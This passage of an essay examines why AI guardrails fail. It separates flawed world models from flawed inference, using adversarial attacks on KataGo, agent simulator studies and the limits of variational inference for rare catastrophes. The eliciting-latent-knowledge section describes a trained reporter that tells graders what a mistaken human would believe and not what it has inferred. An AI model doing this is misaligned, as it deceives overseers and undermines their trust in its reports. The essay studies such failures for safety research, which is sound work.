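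Some sequences of actions would let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system would correctly predict that the camera will show a diamond. It might also represent that the real diamond is gone, since this affects other things it has to predict, but the predicted image would not show the loss.

The obvious remedy might not produce honest answers. It is to train a "reporter", an additional part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would grade its answers in cases where they know the truth, but two different kinds of reporter could score perfectly. One translates the information in the system into an answer, while the other predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when that person is mistaken, which is when an honest answer is most needed.

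A reporter that imitates a person technically makes an inference error when that person is mistaken. More computing power would not correct the error, and might only make the reporter better at predicting what people believe.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that correct grading does not guarantee honesty. They assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its world model, so poor inference plays no part in the result. Their theorem covers training methods that have no preference among agents that perform equally well in training. Such a method may produce an agent that predicts the graders' verdict instead of reporting its beliefs, even if the graders make no mistakes during training, as long as they would make mistakes in some other situation. If the graders do make mistakes during training, and the mistakes follow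 a pattern that the agent can learn, every fully capable agent will predict the verdict.

For example, engineers might train an agent to say whether pieces of code are correct, using code that they can check reliably. Later the agent examines code with a flaw too subtle for them to find. Training gave it no reason to report the flaw instead of calling the code correct, as an engineer would. The theorem shows only that dishonesty is possible in this case, and it does not rule out methods that examine the agent's internals as well as its answers.

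Skalse suggests avoiding the problem by training a model directly on the variables that the specification needs, when developers know the values of those variables. He would rely on this model only in situations similar to those it was trained on. This restriction is sensible, but it excludes unfamiliar situations, where people most need a system to tell them something they don't know.

### LawZero's partial answer

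Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. In the 2026 paper on honesty, Bengio and colleagues respond to the ELK problem by changing the training data to distinguish "a guard wrote that the diamond is in the vault" from "the diamond is in the vault". They would reserve the second form for direct measurements, proofs and similar evidence, and for hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. Whenever the data contain someone's claim, the system must consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation for why the person made it.

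After training, developers would ask whether the diamond is in the vault, not what a guard would write. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to learn about the facts because one fact can explain many reports. A theft, for instance, would explain both an insurance claim and a thief's sudden wealth. The system can also write out its intermediate reasoning in ordinary language, and training penalizes it if the probabilities it assigns to the steps are inconsistent.

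In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same research, Bengio aims for less than a full solution. He accepts that the system might report uncertainty even about things it has learned. But he argues that, with enough data and computing power, people can trust it when it confidently labels a statement true or false. A guardrail could then block actions whenever the system reported uncertainty. For events that are uncertain by nature, developers would ask whether the posterior probability lies within some range, which is a question with a definite answer.

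This would be enough for a cautious guardrail if the system's words kept their ordinary meaning. Bengio says he can't completely rule out that the meanings of unobserved variables will drift, and he suggests tests to detect such drift. If "the diamond is in the vault" came to mean "a careful inspector would conclude that the diamond is in the vault", the system could be confidently wrong about a clever theft. The 2026 paper likewise treats the expectation that factual explanations will win as an unproved premise that needs testing.

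Bengio and colleagues admit that eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is "not fully resolved", because a network might have beliefs it can't express in words. They argue that their safety theorem, about how rarely training would produce a dangerous predictor, doesn't require a complete solution.

### Dividing functions instead of components

People can distinguish a model error from an inference error without finding a separate part of the network for each. They can ask what would have corrected the answer. In the original valve example, where the true risk of an explosion is 1%, a guardrail might wrongly let the valve open for any of these reasons:

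| What went wrong | Risk of explosion implied by the world model | Risk of explosion reported | What could correct it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The world model says the faults never occur together | 0 | 0 | Inspecting more valves |
| Inference overlooks the double fault | 1% | 0 | More or better computation |
| The specification doesn't count explosions as harm | 1% | 1% | A better specification |
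| The system reports what a mistaken inspector would believe | 1% | 0 | A way to make it report what it has inferred |

These distinctions are harder to apply to a language model than to a valve. New data may improve both its knowledge and its reasoning. If the language model corrects an answer after thinking longer about the same evidence, the original mistake was probably in its inference. If it doesn't, the cause remains unclear, because a system can overlook the same hypothesis however long it thinks. Researchers can get a clearer result by giving a system a clear goal and a world model they know is right, then checking whether it still makes bad decisions.

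## Experiments in which the model is right and the decisions are wrong

Board games come closest to giving a program a perfect world model. Nobody disputes what counts as winning, and a program that knows the rules can lose a winning position only through an inference error. Researchers have used these games to study how bad such errors can be in programs that play far better than any human.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak play

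*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) studied KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo has the rules of Go built in, and its neural network learned from games the program played against itself. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. Before each move, a tree search plays out the suggestions under the real rules and uses the network's estimates to judge the resulting positions. Search is usually measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

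The researchers trained an adversary program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves, but it could use KataGo's network to predict the replies. An early version got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing whenever a pass could still change the result, and the early version lost all 1,000 of its games.

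They trained another adversary against the repaired KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. It also works without the ban on passing:

| KataGo's search per move | Games played | Games the adversary won |
| --- | --- | --- |
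| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last figure comes from only 50 games, and the true rate is probably between 58% and 84%.

The adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its method by studying its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. In a typical loss, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

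A winning position in Go is winning against every possible opponent, so a correct calculation would have found an answer to whatever the adversary played, even though KataGo had a wrong model of its opponent. People can easily teach novices how to defend against this attack. KataGo's search assumes that the other player chooses moves much as KataGo would, and the adversary doesn't, which explains why the search never looked for the answer.

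The experiment shows that a system that has the rules exactly right can still be confidently and badly wrong, but not how often this happens when nobody is trying to cause it. Players had used KataGo heavily since 2019, and the researchers knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness.

### How a large search misses a short sequence

A program can examine millions of positions and still overlook a capture that an amateur would see, because tree search distributes its visits very unevenly.

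Suppose the program is considering a move to which the opponent has 30 possible replies. After 29 of them, the program has a 90% chance of winning, but after the other one, the opponent can force a win. The move is a blunder, because a competent opponent will choose that reply. A search that averaged over the replies would give the move an 87% chance of winning.

Real programs do better than this, since they shift their visits towards replies that are turning out well for the opponent. But the killing reply may look harmless until the search finds the follow-up. If the network gives the reply and the follow-up a probability of one in a thousand each, only about one early visit in a million reaches the follow-up. A search with 4,096 visits will almost certainly miss it, while one with ten million will probably find it. A program that checked every reply and every follow-up would need to look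 at only 30 × 30 = 900 positions.

But checking every sequence becomes impossible a few moves later. Ten moves ahead there are about 600 trillion sequences, so a program has to guess which ones to ignore. In KataGo the guess comes from the network, which seems to misjudge rings. Wang, Gleave and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activity was similar until layer 26, where a few components differed sharply. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same components. This locates the fault in the network, although it doesn't fully explain why the network misjudges rings.

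### Attempts to repair KataGo

If the weakness were a single flaw, further training should remove it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new adversaries against each improved program.

KataGo's developer had already begun starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions that people had collected. Tseng and colleagues tested two networks trained this way. They also trained an adversary and KataGo in turn to beat each other, for nine rounds. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might miss a large ring, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

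| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Games the attack won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 network) | A "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More such practice (May 2024 network) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

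The gift attack is especially informative about inference because KataGo had the relevant information but failed to work out its consequences a few moves ahead. In this attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and needs to take one back, but Go's superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier position, blocks the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule currently forbids.

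All the other attacks in the table use rings, and a human player can answer each variation about as easily as the last. KataGo apparently learned to handle the rings it had practised on without learning the general principle. Switching to a new type of network, a vision transformer, didn't help much either. Even the original adversary, which had never played against the new network, won 2.5% of its games against it.

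Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause. A program that trains only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side punishes the other's mistakes about rings. They have not tested this directly, but they suggest that training against more varied opponents might help.

### Games with known answers

Nobody can compute perfect play in Go, so researchers can't say exactly how far KataGo falls short of it. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) instead uses two games small enough for a computer to work out the correct result of each position. It trains programs with AlphaZero's method, in which a program learns entirely from self-play, and compares their play with the exact answers. The programs sometimes had a winning position and failed to keep it.

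The comparison also suggests how self-play can preserve an error. AlphaZero's value network learns from who won each practice game. Suppose a position is lost against perfect play, but the program wins from it because its opponent, a copy of itself, makes a mistake. The network then learns to rate a losing position as a winning one. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* counts such positions and attributes the errors to the search giving the network too weak a signal to learn from. The experiments support this explanation but don't rule out others, such as the size of the network or the amount of search. They also cover only two small games, so the findings may not hold for larger ones.

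A program's ordinary results may be a poor guide to its worst ones. In experiments with a card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found agents that were closely matched when they played each other. Against an opponent trained to exploit them, their results differed by 28 percentage points. The researchers trained this opponent only once per agent, so some of the gap may be luck. But a developer who had compared the agents only with each other would have had no reason to expect the gap.

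### Agents with a perfect simulator

Games provide little evidence about whether a general-purpose AI agent would use an accurate world model well. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. They gave a nearly ideal tool to nine models that process images and text. At any step, an agent could copy the current environment, try an action in the copy and see the result. The copy follows the same rules as the original, so its predictions are correct.

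The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, find their way through a realistic building, move objects with a robot arm, and solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Each model did these tasks once without the simulator and once with the option of using it.

| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Episodes in which the model used it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
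| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | nearly 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse with a perfect simulator than without one. Qian and colleagues describe the drops as up to 5%, but Llama-4-Maverick lost 8 points. Only the two GPT-5 models improved on average. The usage rates imply 684 episodes per model in each condition, so gains of one or two points could easily be chance, and the GPT-5 results are better evidence that the simulator did not hurt those models than that it helped them. GPT-5's largest gain was on the frozen lake, from 77% to 89%, a difference of about eight episodes out of 64.

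Qian and colleagues also report that some models used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases. That figure comes from a separate set of questions about pictures, where five of the nine models almost never used the simulator and GPT-5 never did. Ignoring it may have been sensible, because it was a video generator that sometimes produced faulty images. The figures from the exact copy are therefore the relevant ones here.

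Across the study, the agents misused about 15% of the predictions they obtained. To find out how, the researchers examined 60 cases by hand, sorted the causes into categories and had GPT-4o label the rest. Its labels agreed with theirs in 82% of the 60 cases. In the four agent tasks, the most common problems were getting stuck in loops and replanning repeatedly without making progress. Agents also misread the simulator's output.

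The agents tended to simulate the plan they already favoured, to confirm it. This works when the plan is roughly right, but otherwise the agent never sees the alternative it should have considered, however accurate the simulator is. The habit resembles the missing modes that worry Bengio. Qian and colleagues suggest having agents propose several possibilities, simulate each and compare the results.

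In another condition, the researchers told the agents to simulate every action before taking it. Success fell further on every task. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B it dropped to 24%, compared with 37% when the simulator was unavailable. The step limit offers a simpler explanation for this drop than bad inference. Episodes end after 15 steps, and in the published procedure each simulation uses up a step. Qwen2.5-VL-72B ran between eight and nine simulations per episode on average, which left it fewer than four real moves, compared with about eight without the simulator. Qian and colleagues say that step counts did not differ meaningfully between conditions, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures. The limit may also explain part of the loss when simulation was optional, but in that condition the agents chose how many steps to use for simulation, so a bad choice was their own mistake.

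The study isolates faulty inference less cleanly than the Go experiments do. The simulator was perfect, but the agents still had to recognize what was in an image, and an agent that mistakes a hole for solid ice will also misread a correct prediction. Qian and colleagues also measured success, not harm. On the frozen lake, falling through the ice and running out of time both count as failures, though only the fall harms the agent.

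### Whether scale removes the errors

If inference errors disappeared as systems grew, they would be a temporary nuisance. The experiments give a mixed answer that depends on what grows.

More search usually helps KataGo resist these attacks. After the nine-round arms race, Tseng and colleagues tested the final version of KataGo by training a new adversary against it from an early starting point. The adversary won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits and 4% when it used 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that a ring attack on the December 2023 network won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The gift attack also becomes less effective as search increases, as one would expect of a mistake only a few moves deep.

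But the benefit of more search varies greatly between attacks. In the original experiment, the adversary's win rate fell from 97% to 72% as KataGo's search increased about 2,400-fold. Wang, Gleave and colleagues conclude that search makes a program more robust but is not enough to make it fully robust.

More training removes the failures it targets. After practice on ring positions, KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary, and the final program of the nine-round arms race beat all the earlier adversaries nearly every time. Attackers then found new versions with far less computing than the defenders had used. The adversary that won 81% of games took less than 5% of the computing that went into its target. Within the arms race, however, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might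 eventually cover the whole space of possible attacks. They did not test any network later than May 2024.

Larger language models were not consistently better at using a simulator. In the Qwen family, the smallest model lost no points when given access to one, while the two larger models lost six and four. The smallest hardly used the simulator, which limits how much it could lose. The difference between generations was clearer, with GPT-4o losing four points and GPT-5 losing none. But even with access to a perfect simulator, GPT-5 failed more than half of all episodes and solved only 14% of the Sokoban puzzles.

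GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the researchers left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost. Newer models may well have overcome some of these failures, so the falls in success are evidence about the models in the table, not a basis for predicting how a model released in late 2026 would behave. The Go results are harder to dismiss as outdated, because KataGo was already far better than any human at the task it failed.

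### When the system has learned its model

In most AI systems, nobody supplies the rules, so researchers need other ways to tell model errors from inference errors.

One method is to examine a network's internal activity. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) studies networks that learned a board game from sequences of moves without being told the rules. The researchers constructed valid sequences that led a network to predict an illegal next move. They also trained a probe, a small additional model that estimates where the pieces are from the network's internal activity. They could then check whether the illegal move would have been legal on the estimated board. If so, the network may have reasoned correctly about a wrong board; otherwise, the estimated board can't explain the error.

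Attacks aimed at the reported board were not effective at causing illegal moves. The researchers had hoped that training a network to represent the board better would make its moves more reliable, but the improvement was negligible. A network can apparently contain a readable representation of the board without using it to choose moves, so finding an accurate world model inside a system is weak evidence that the system's decisions depend on it.

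Another method is to change a question in ways that don't affect the correct answer. *TsuGO* (2026) tests language models on whether groups of stones in Go can survive, and for 300 problems it also rotates the board, reflects it or swaps the colours. A model whose answer changes is probably relying on familiar patterns or coordinates instead of working through the rules. A model that passes may still be consistently wrong, so the test can reveal one kind of bad inference but can't show that a model's inference is good.

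For robots and other systems that act in the physical world, there are many more places to look. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang and colleagues (a different team from the Go researchers) divide a system into six stages. The valve shows what could go wrong at each one:

| Stage | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- |
| Data and observations | The records contain no valve with both faults |
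| State and memory | An inspector reports a cracked seal, and the system later loses track of it |
| Dynamics and imagination | The system knows about both faults but predicts that the valve will open safely |
| Evaluation and planning | The system predicts an explosion but still ranks opening the valve first |
| Action and control | The system decides in time to close the valve, but the command arrives late |
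| Feedback and update | An operator overrides the system, which records the result as if its own action had caused it |

The survey assigns each failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong. It attributes a bad plan to the data if a missing record led to a wrong prediction, and to the planning if the predictions were accurate but the planner did not account for a known risk. A planner with correct predictions can also fail by applying the wrong rule, such as limiting the average harm over many runs when the designers wanted to limit the harm in each run.

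These stages don't match the distinction between model errors and inference errors. The reasoner that follows only the most probable state of the valve has correct general knowledge, but it drops the double fault when it estimates the valve's condition, so the survey's rule would place its failure under "state and memory". A simulation that omits an unlikely branch would fall under "dynamics and imagination". Counting only the survey's planning failures would miss both and underestimate how often inference goes wrong.

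Much of the evidence doesn't allow such a count because, as Wang and colleagues stress, a collision or a low score doesn't reveal which stage failed first. To trace the cause, researchers need a record of what the system observed, what state it inferred, which alternatives it predicted, what it chose and what it did. Studies of real machines often lack these records. Wang and colleagues give the example of robots that do worse in reality than in simulation. The cause could be a bad world model, but it could also be timing, the controller or a poorly specified goal, and better performance after a correction doesn't settle which it was.

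### An experiment that would separate the causes

Most of these studies vary only one thing. The Go experiments keep the model perfect and vary the opponent or the search, while Cao and Bansal's robot experiments, described earlier, degrade the world model. To find out how much each kind of error matters, researchers would have to test both good and bad world models with both good and bad planners.

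The valve shows why all the combinations are necessary. Suppose a guardrail judges 10,000 valves, each of which has both faults with probability 1%. The false model says that the two faults never occur together. The poor inference method follows only the most probable state. The expected numbers of explosions are:

| | Exact inference | Most probable state only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct model | 0 | 100 |
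| False model | 100 | 100 |

A researcher who improved only the inference while the model was still false would see no change, and might wrongly conclude that inference doesn't matter. Improving only the model while inference was still poor would also change nothing, and could lead a researcher to dismiss the model instead. The number of refusals also matters when reading the table, because the guardrail with no explosions avoids them by keeping 9,900 safe valves shut.

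A better planner may do more harm when the model is wrong, because a thorough search is more likely to find a plan that looks good only because of the model's mistake. Detecting this effect requires a crossed design, which tests each planner with each model.

The "bad" model also has to be chosen with some care, because a world model can make blurrier predictions without changing any decision, and swapping in such a model would test nothing. Wang and colleagues call an error "decision-critical" if it changes something relevant to safety, such as which plans are acceptable or which one ranks as safest. The bad model in a crossed experiment should have decision-critical errors of varying severity, so that researchers can compare a small flaw in the model with a small flaw in the planner.

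Exact inference is possible only in small environments, so the two solved games are a better starting point than Go or a robot arm. Researchers could then measure the planner's shortfall, which the simulation lemma takes as given. They could give the weaker planners more and more search and see whether the harm falls to zero or levels off. Simulations shouldn't count towards the limit on real actions, or the experiment would repeat the ambiguity in the study by Qian and colleagues.

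The hardest requirement is to measure harm instead of average success. In the valve example, even the worst combinations avoid an explosion 99% of the time. If a planner causes a disaster only once in 10,000 episodes, a test of 684 episodes has a 93% chance of missing it.

Researchers could deal with this by planting traps, or by training an adversary to look for them, and then correcting for how often such traps arise naturally. If a planner falls into a fifth of the planted traps, and a trap like these occurs once in 50,000 ordinary decisions, it will cause about one disaster in 250,000 decisions. The correction is accurate only if the estimate of how common the traps are is accurate, and it covers only the kinds of trap that researchers thought to plant or the adversary found.

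## Rare catastrophes and what approximate inference leaves out

Statisticians usually judge an approximate inference method by how closely its answers match the exact ones overall. A method can do well by that standard and still lead to a disastrous action, because the usual measures of closeness don't weight errors by their consequences.

### A small error and a wrong decision

Suppose a system's exact posterior assigns 95% probability to a safe state and 5% to a disastrous one. Acting gains 1 in the safe state and loses 100 in the disastrous one, while doing nothing has a value of 0. The expected value of acting is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05, so the system should do nothing. If it uses an approximation that keeps only the safe state, it calculates an expected value of +1 and acts.

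Variational methods would rate this approximation as a good one. They usually look for the distribution q with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_x q(x) × ln(q(x) / p(x))

The approximation gives the disaster zero probability, so the disaster adds nothing to the sum. The safe state adds ln(1 / 0.95), which is 0.051 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A perfect match would have a divergence of zero. The formula doesn't include how bad each outcome is, so the divergence would still be 0.051 if the loss from the disaster were a billion.

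The divergence in the other direction, KL(p‖q), weights each state by its exact probability, so it includes the term 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0), which is infinite. The choice of error measure therefore decides whether the approximation counts as nearly perfect or unacceptable. Most variational methods use the first direction. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, attribute this largely to convenience, because that direction needs averages only over q, which the designer chose to be easy to compute with.

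Switching direction doesn't solve the problem, though. The infinite penalty disappears as soon as the approximation gives the disaster any probability at all:

| Probability given to the disaster | KL(q‖p) | KL(p‖q) | Estimated value of acting | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (exact) | 0 | 0 | −4.05 | Do nothing |
| 0 | 0.051 | Infinite | +1 | Act |
| One in a million | 0.051 | 0.49 | About +1 | Act |
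| 20% | 0.14 | 0.09 | −19.2 | Do nothing |
| 60% | 1.15 | 0.70 | −59.6 | Do nothing |

By either measure, the approximation that puts the probability of disaster at one in a million scores better than the one that puts it at 60%, but only the second leads to the right decision. Acting is worthwhile only if the probability of disaster is below 1 in 101, or about 1%, and neither divergence depends on that threshold.

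A small enough divergence does guarantee a good decision. By Pinsker's inequality, the error in any probability is at most the square root of half the divergence. The stakes here span 101 points, so guaranteeing an estimated value within one point of the exact value requires a divergence below about 0.0002. If the disaster meant a loss of a million points, the divergence would have to be below about two trillionths. Huggins and colleagues note that the divergences of real variational approximations can easily range from 1 to nearly 500.

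### A nuclear plant with an uncertain temperature

In *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011) argue that approximate inference should take account of the decision it serves. A system with an exact posterior can work out the probabilities first and consider the stakes afterwards, but a system with an approximate posterior may have to consider the stakes during inference to decide which errors are acceptable.

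In their example, the operator of a nuclear plant doesn't know its temperature. Running the plant above a critical temperature causes a meltdown, while shutting it down causes a moderate loss at any temperature. The posterior has a large peak at ordinary temperatures and a small one near the critical temperature, and the operator approximates it with a single bell curve.

To put numbers on this, suppose the temperature is around 300°C with probability 95% and around 400°C with probability 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees in each case. The plant melts down above 390°C. The exact risk is then 4.9%. If the stakes are the same as before, running is worthwhile only below about 1%. Three bell curves give three different answers:

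| How the operator chooses the curve | Mean | Standard deviation | Estimated risk | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest KL(q‖p) | 300°C | 5 | Practically zero | Run |
| Smallest KL(p‖q) | 305°C | 22 | 0.007% | Run |
| Smallest extra loss (one example) | 305°C | 40 | 1.7% | Shut down |

The first curve covers the large peak but misses the small one, and its divergence is again 0.051. The second has the same mean and variance as the posterior, but its tail is so thin at 390°C that it understates the risk nearly 700-fold.

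The third curve comes from the measure that Lacoste-Julien and colleagues propose. They use the exact posterior to calculate how much worse the approximation's recommended decision is than the best decision. This extra loss is about 4 for the first two curves and zero for the third. Many other curves also score zero, because there are only two possible decisions and any curve that recommends a shutdown picks the best one.

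The third curve is inaccurate in other respects. It gives a 1.7% probability to temperatures below 220°C, where the exact posterior has almost none, so it could cause a false alarm if the operator next asked whether the reactor was too cold. A system that answered many kinds of question might need a different approximation for each, which would remove much of the benefit of training one network in advance.

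### The difficulty of calibrating to the loss

Measuring the extra loss requires the exact posterior, which the system cannot compute. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that starts with a provisional decision, multiplies the posterior by that decision's payoff in each state, and fits a simple distribution to the result. It then uses this distribution to choose a new decision, and repeats. Payoffs must be positive, so the algorithm first adds a constant larger than the greatest possible loss.

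This procedure can get stuck on the wrong decision. In the 95-to-5 example, adding 101 to every payoff gives acting a payoff of 102 in the safe state and 1 in the disastrous one, while doing nothing always has a payoff of 101. If the provisional decision is to act, the safe state gets a weight of 0.95 × 102 = 96.9, and the disastrous state gets only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 because acting has such a low payoff there. The algorithm then uses these weights to average the logarithms of the payoffs. The averages are 4.623 for acting and 4.615 for doing nothing, so it keeps recommending the action.

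The method gives the right answer if it starts from "do nothing" or uses a constant of 1,000. But Lacoste-Julien and colleagues point out that it turns into ordinary variational inference as the constant grows. For the nuclear plant, a large enough constant would produce the first curve again.

Their experiments, on a standard classification method, suggest that calibrating to the loss improves decisions, and that it helps more when some mistakes are worse than others. Later work applies the idea to neural networks. *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cobb, Roberts and Gal, 2018) adds a training penalty that depends on how bad each mistake would be, and demonstrates it on a medical example and on labelling images for self-driving cars. *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) instead corrects a network's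 predictions after inference, whatever method produced them.

These methods take the stakes into account, but even a method that assigns a large loss to a meltdown still has to find the conditions that lead to one.

### Large errors behind a small divergence

Huggins and colleagues prove that a small divergence can accompany large errors even when the posterior has one peak, rather than two as in the nuclear example. The means of two single-peaked distributions can differ by any number of standard deviations while their divergence stays below 0.9. The exact variance can also be any number of times larger than the approximate one while the divergence stays below 0.12.

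Their construction for the variance shows what this could mean for rare events. The approximation is a standard bell curve, and the exact posterior is a Student's t-distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has much heavier tails. In the extreme case, the exact distribution gives about a 1% chance of a value more than 10 units from the centre, while the bell curve gives less than one in 10^22. If values that far out were catastrophic, a system using the bell curve would treat a 1% risk as practically impossible, even though the divergence would be only about 0.12.

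Huggins and colleagues recommend Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. In the nuclear example, turning the first curve into the posterior means moving 5% of the probability by 100 degrees, so the distance is about 5 degrees. They prove that the error in the mean can't exceed this distance. A version of the distance also limits the error in the standard deviation. They also show how to calculate an upper limit on the distance from quantities that variational methods already produce, as long as the tails aren't too heavy.

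This improves estimates of quantities, but it helps less with predicting whether a quantity will cross a threshold. Suppose an approximation puts 5% of the probability at 389°C when it belongs at 391°C. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.1°C, but the approximation misses the entire risk of a meltdown.

### How many samples a rare disaster takes

Sampling from the exact posterior avoids these distortions, but the samples may not include a rare outcome. If an action has a risk r of causing harm, the chance that none of n independent samples includes that harm is (1 − r)^n. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that 100 samples include no harm.

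If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a harm valued at −10,000, and a safe outcome is valued at 1, the expected value of acting is about −9. A system that estimates this value by averaging over a hundred samples will still act about nine times out of ten, because that is how often the harm is missing from its samples.

To have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, the system needs about 3/r samples. The same calculation gives the number of clean samples needed to show, at 95% confidence, that the risk is below r. Estimating the risk to within about 10% takes roughly 100/r samples:

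| Risk | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing the harm | Samples to estimate the risk to within about 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

If each sample took a second to simulate, three million would take 35 days, for a single action.

Mean squared error, another common measure of accuracy, makes the problem worse. With N samples, the estimate of a risk r has an average squared error of about r/N. A system that draws no samples and always answers "zero" has a squared error of r², which is smaller whenever the risk is below 1 in N. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, answering "zero" has about one-tenth the squared error of an estimate from a hundred samples. Designers who chose between these inference methods by mean squared error would therefore pick the one that never warns of a risk.

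### Sampling where the harm is

The standard remedy is importance sampling. The system draws cases from a distribution g that makes harmful cases more likely, then corrects for this by giving each case x the weight p(x)/g(x), where p(x) is the exact probability of x. The estimated risk is the total weight of the harmful cases divided by the number of draws.

Suppose a single known state causes the disaster and has a probability of one in a million. If g gives that state a probability of one half, each harmful draw has a weight of 0.000001 / 0.5, or two in a million. With 48 harmful draws out of 100, the estimate is 0.96 in a million. An estimate from a hundred draws will typically be within about 10% of the true risk. Plain sampling would need a hundred million draws to be as accurate.

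The method saves so much work because g already directs samples to the danger. Bengio's problem of missing modes arises again if g never proposes another route to disaster. If that route has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the estimate will still be about one in a million, a hundred times too low, and the draws will vary as little as before.

It hardly helps if g proposes the other route only once in a million draws. The estimate is then correct on average, but 99.99% of hundred-draw runs will miss the route. In the rest, a single draw with a weight of 100 will push the estimated risk to about 100%.

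Statisticians check for this with k-hat, a number calculated from the largest weights. A value up to 0.5 is supposed to indicate a good approximation, but Huggins and colleagues found poor approximations with low values. The 95-to-5 example suggests how that can happen. If the system draws only from the safe state, every draw has the same weight, 0.95, and nothing looks wrong. If the exact probabilities were available, the average weight of 0.95 instead of 1 would show that 5% of the probability is elsewhere. Usually, though, the system can compute the posterior only up to an unknown constant, so it can't make this check.

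### Rare outputs of a fully known network

These methods are easiest to evaluate when nothing about the world is uncertain. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, with only one, two or four layers. Each network always output the token (a word or part of a word) with the highest score, and they estimated how often a particular rare token would come out. Because they knew every weight in each network and exactly how its inputs were generated, any error in the estimates came from computation.

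The tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use 2^16 (about 65,000) runs of the network. Plain sampling on that budget would miss a one-in-100,000 token about half the time and would almost never see a one-in-a-billion token. To get reference values, Wu and Hilton ran each network 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) times. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in that many runs, so the reference values for the rarest tokens are rough.

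They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare token, then corrects for the search as described above.
- Activation extrapolation runs the network on random inputs, fits a distribution to the scores it gives possible tokens, and extrapolates to cases in which the rare token would score highest.

Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. So a system can estimate risks that it would almost never come across by chance, at least in small networks with precisely specified inputs.

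Wu and Hilton also explain that importance sampling fails when it can't find an input that produces the output, and finding one can be much harder than estimating the probability. Their example is SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into 256 apparently random bits. Suppose a network misbehaves only when the first 100 of those bits are zero. Anyone who understood the network could estimate the probability as 1 in 2^100 without finding such an input, but nobody knows a practical way to find the one that importance sampling needs.

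A failure that rare can still matter, because its probability depends on which inputs the network receives. Wu and Hilton study rare outputs because a change in circumstances can make them much more common. In the SHA-256 case, someone who already had an input that triggers the failure could type it in.

### Estimating a risk without sampling

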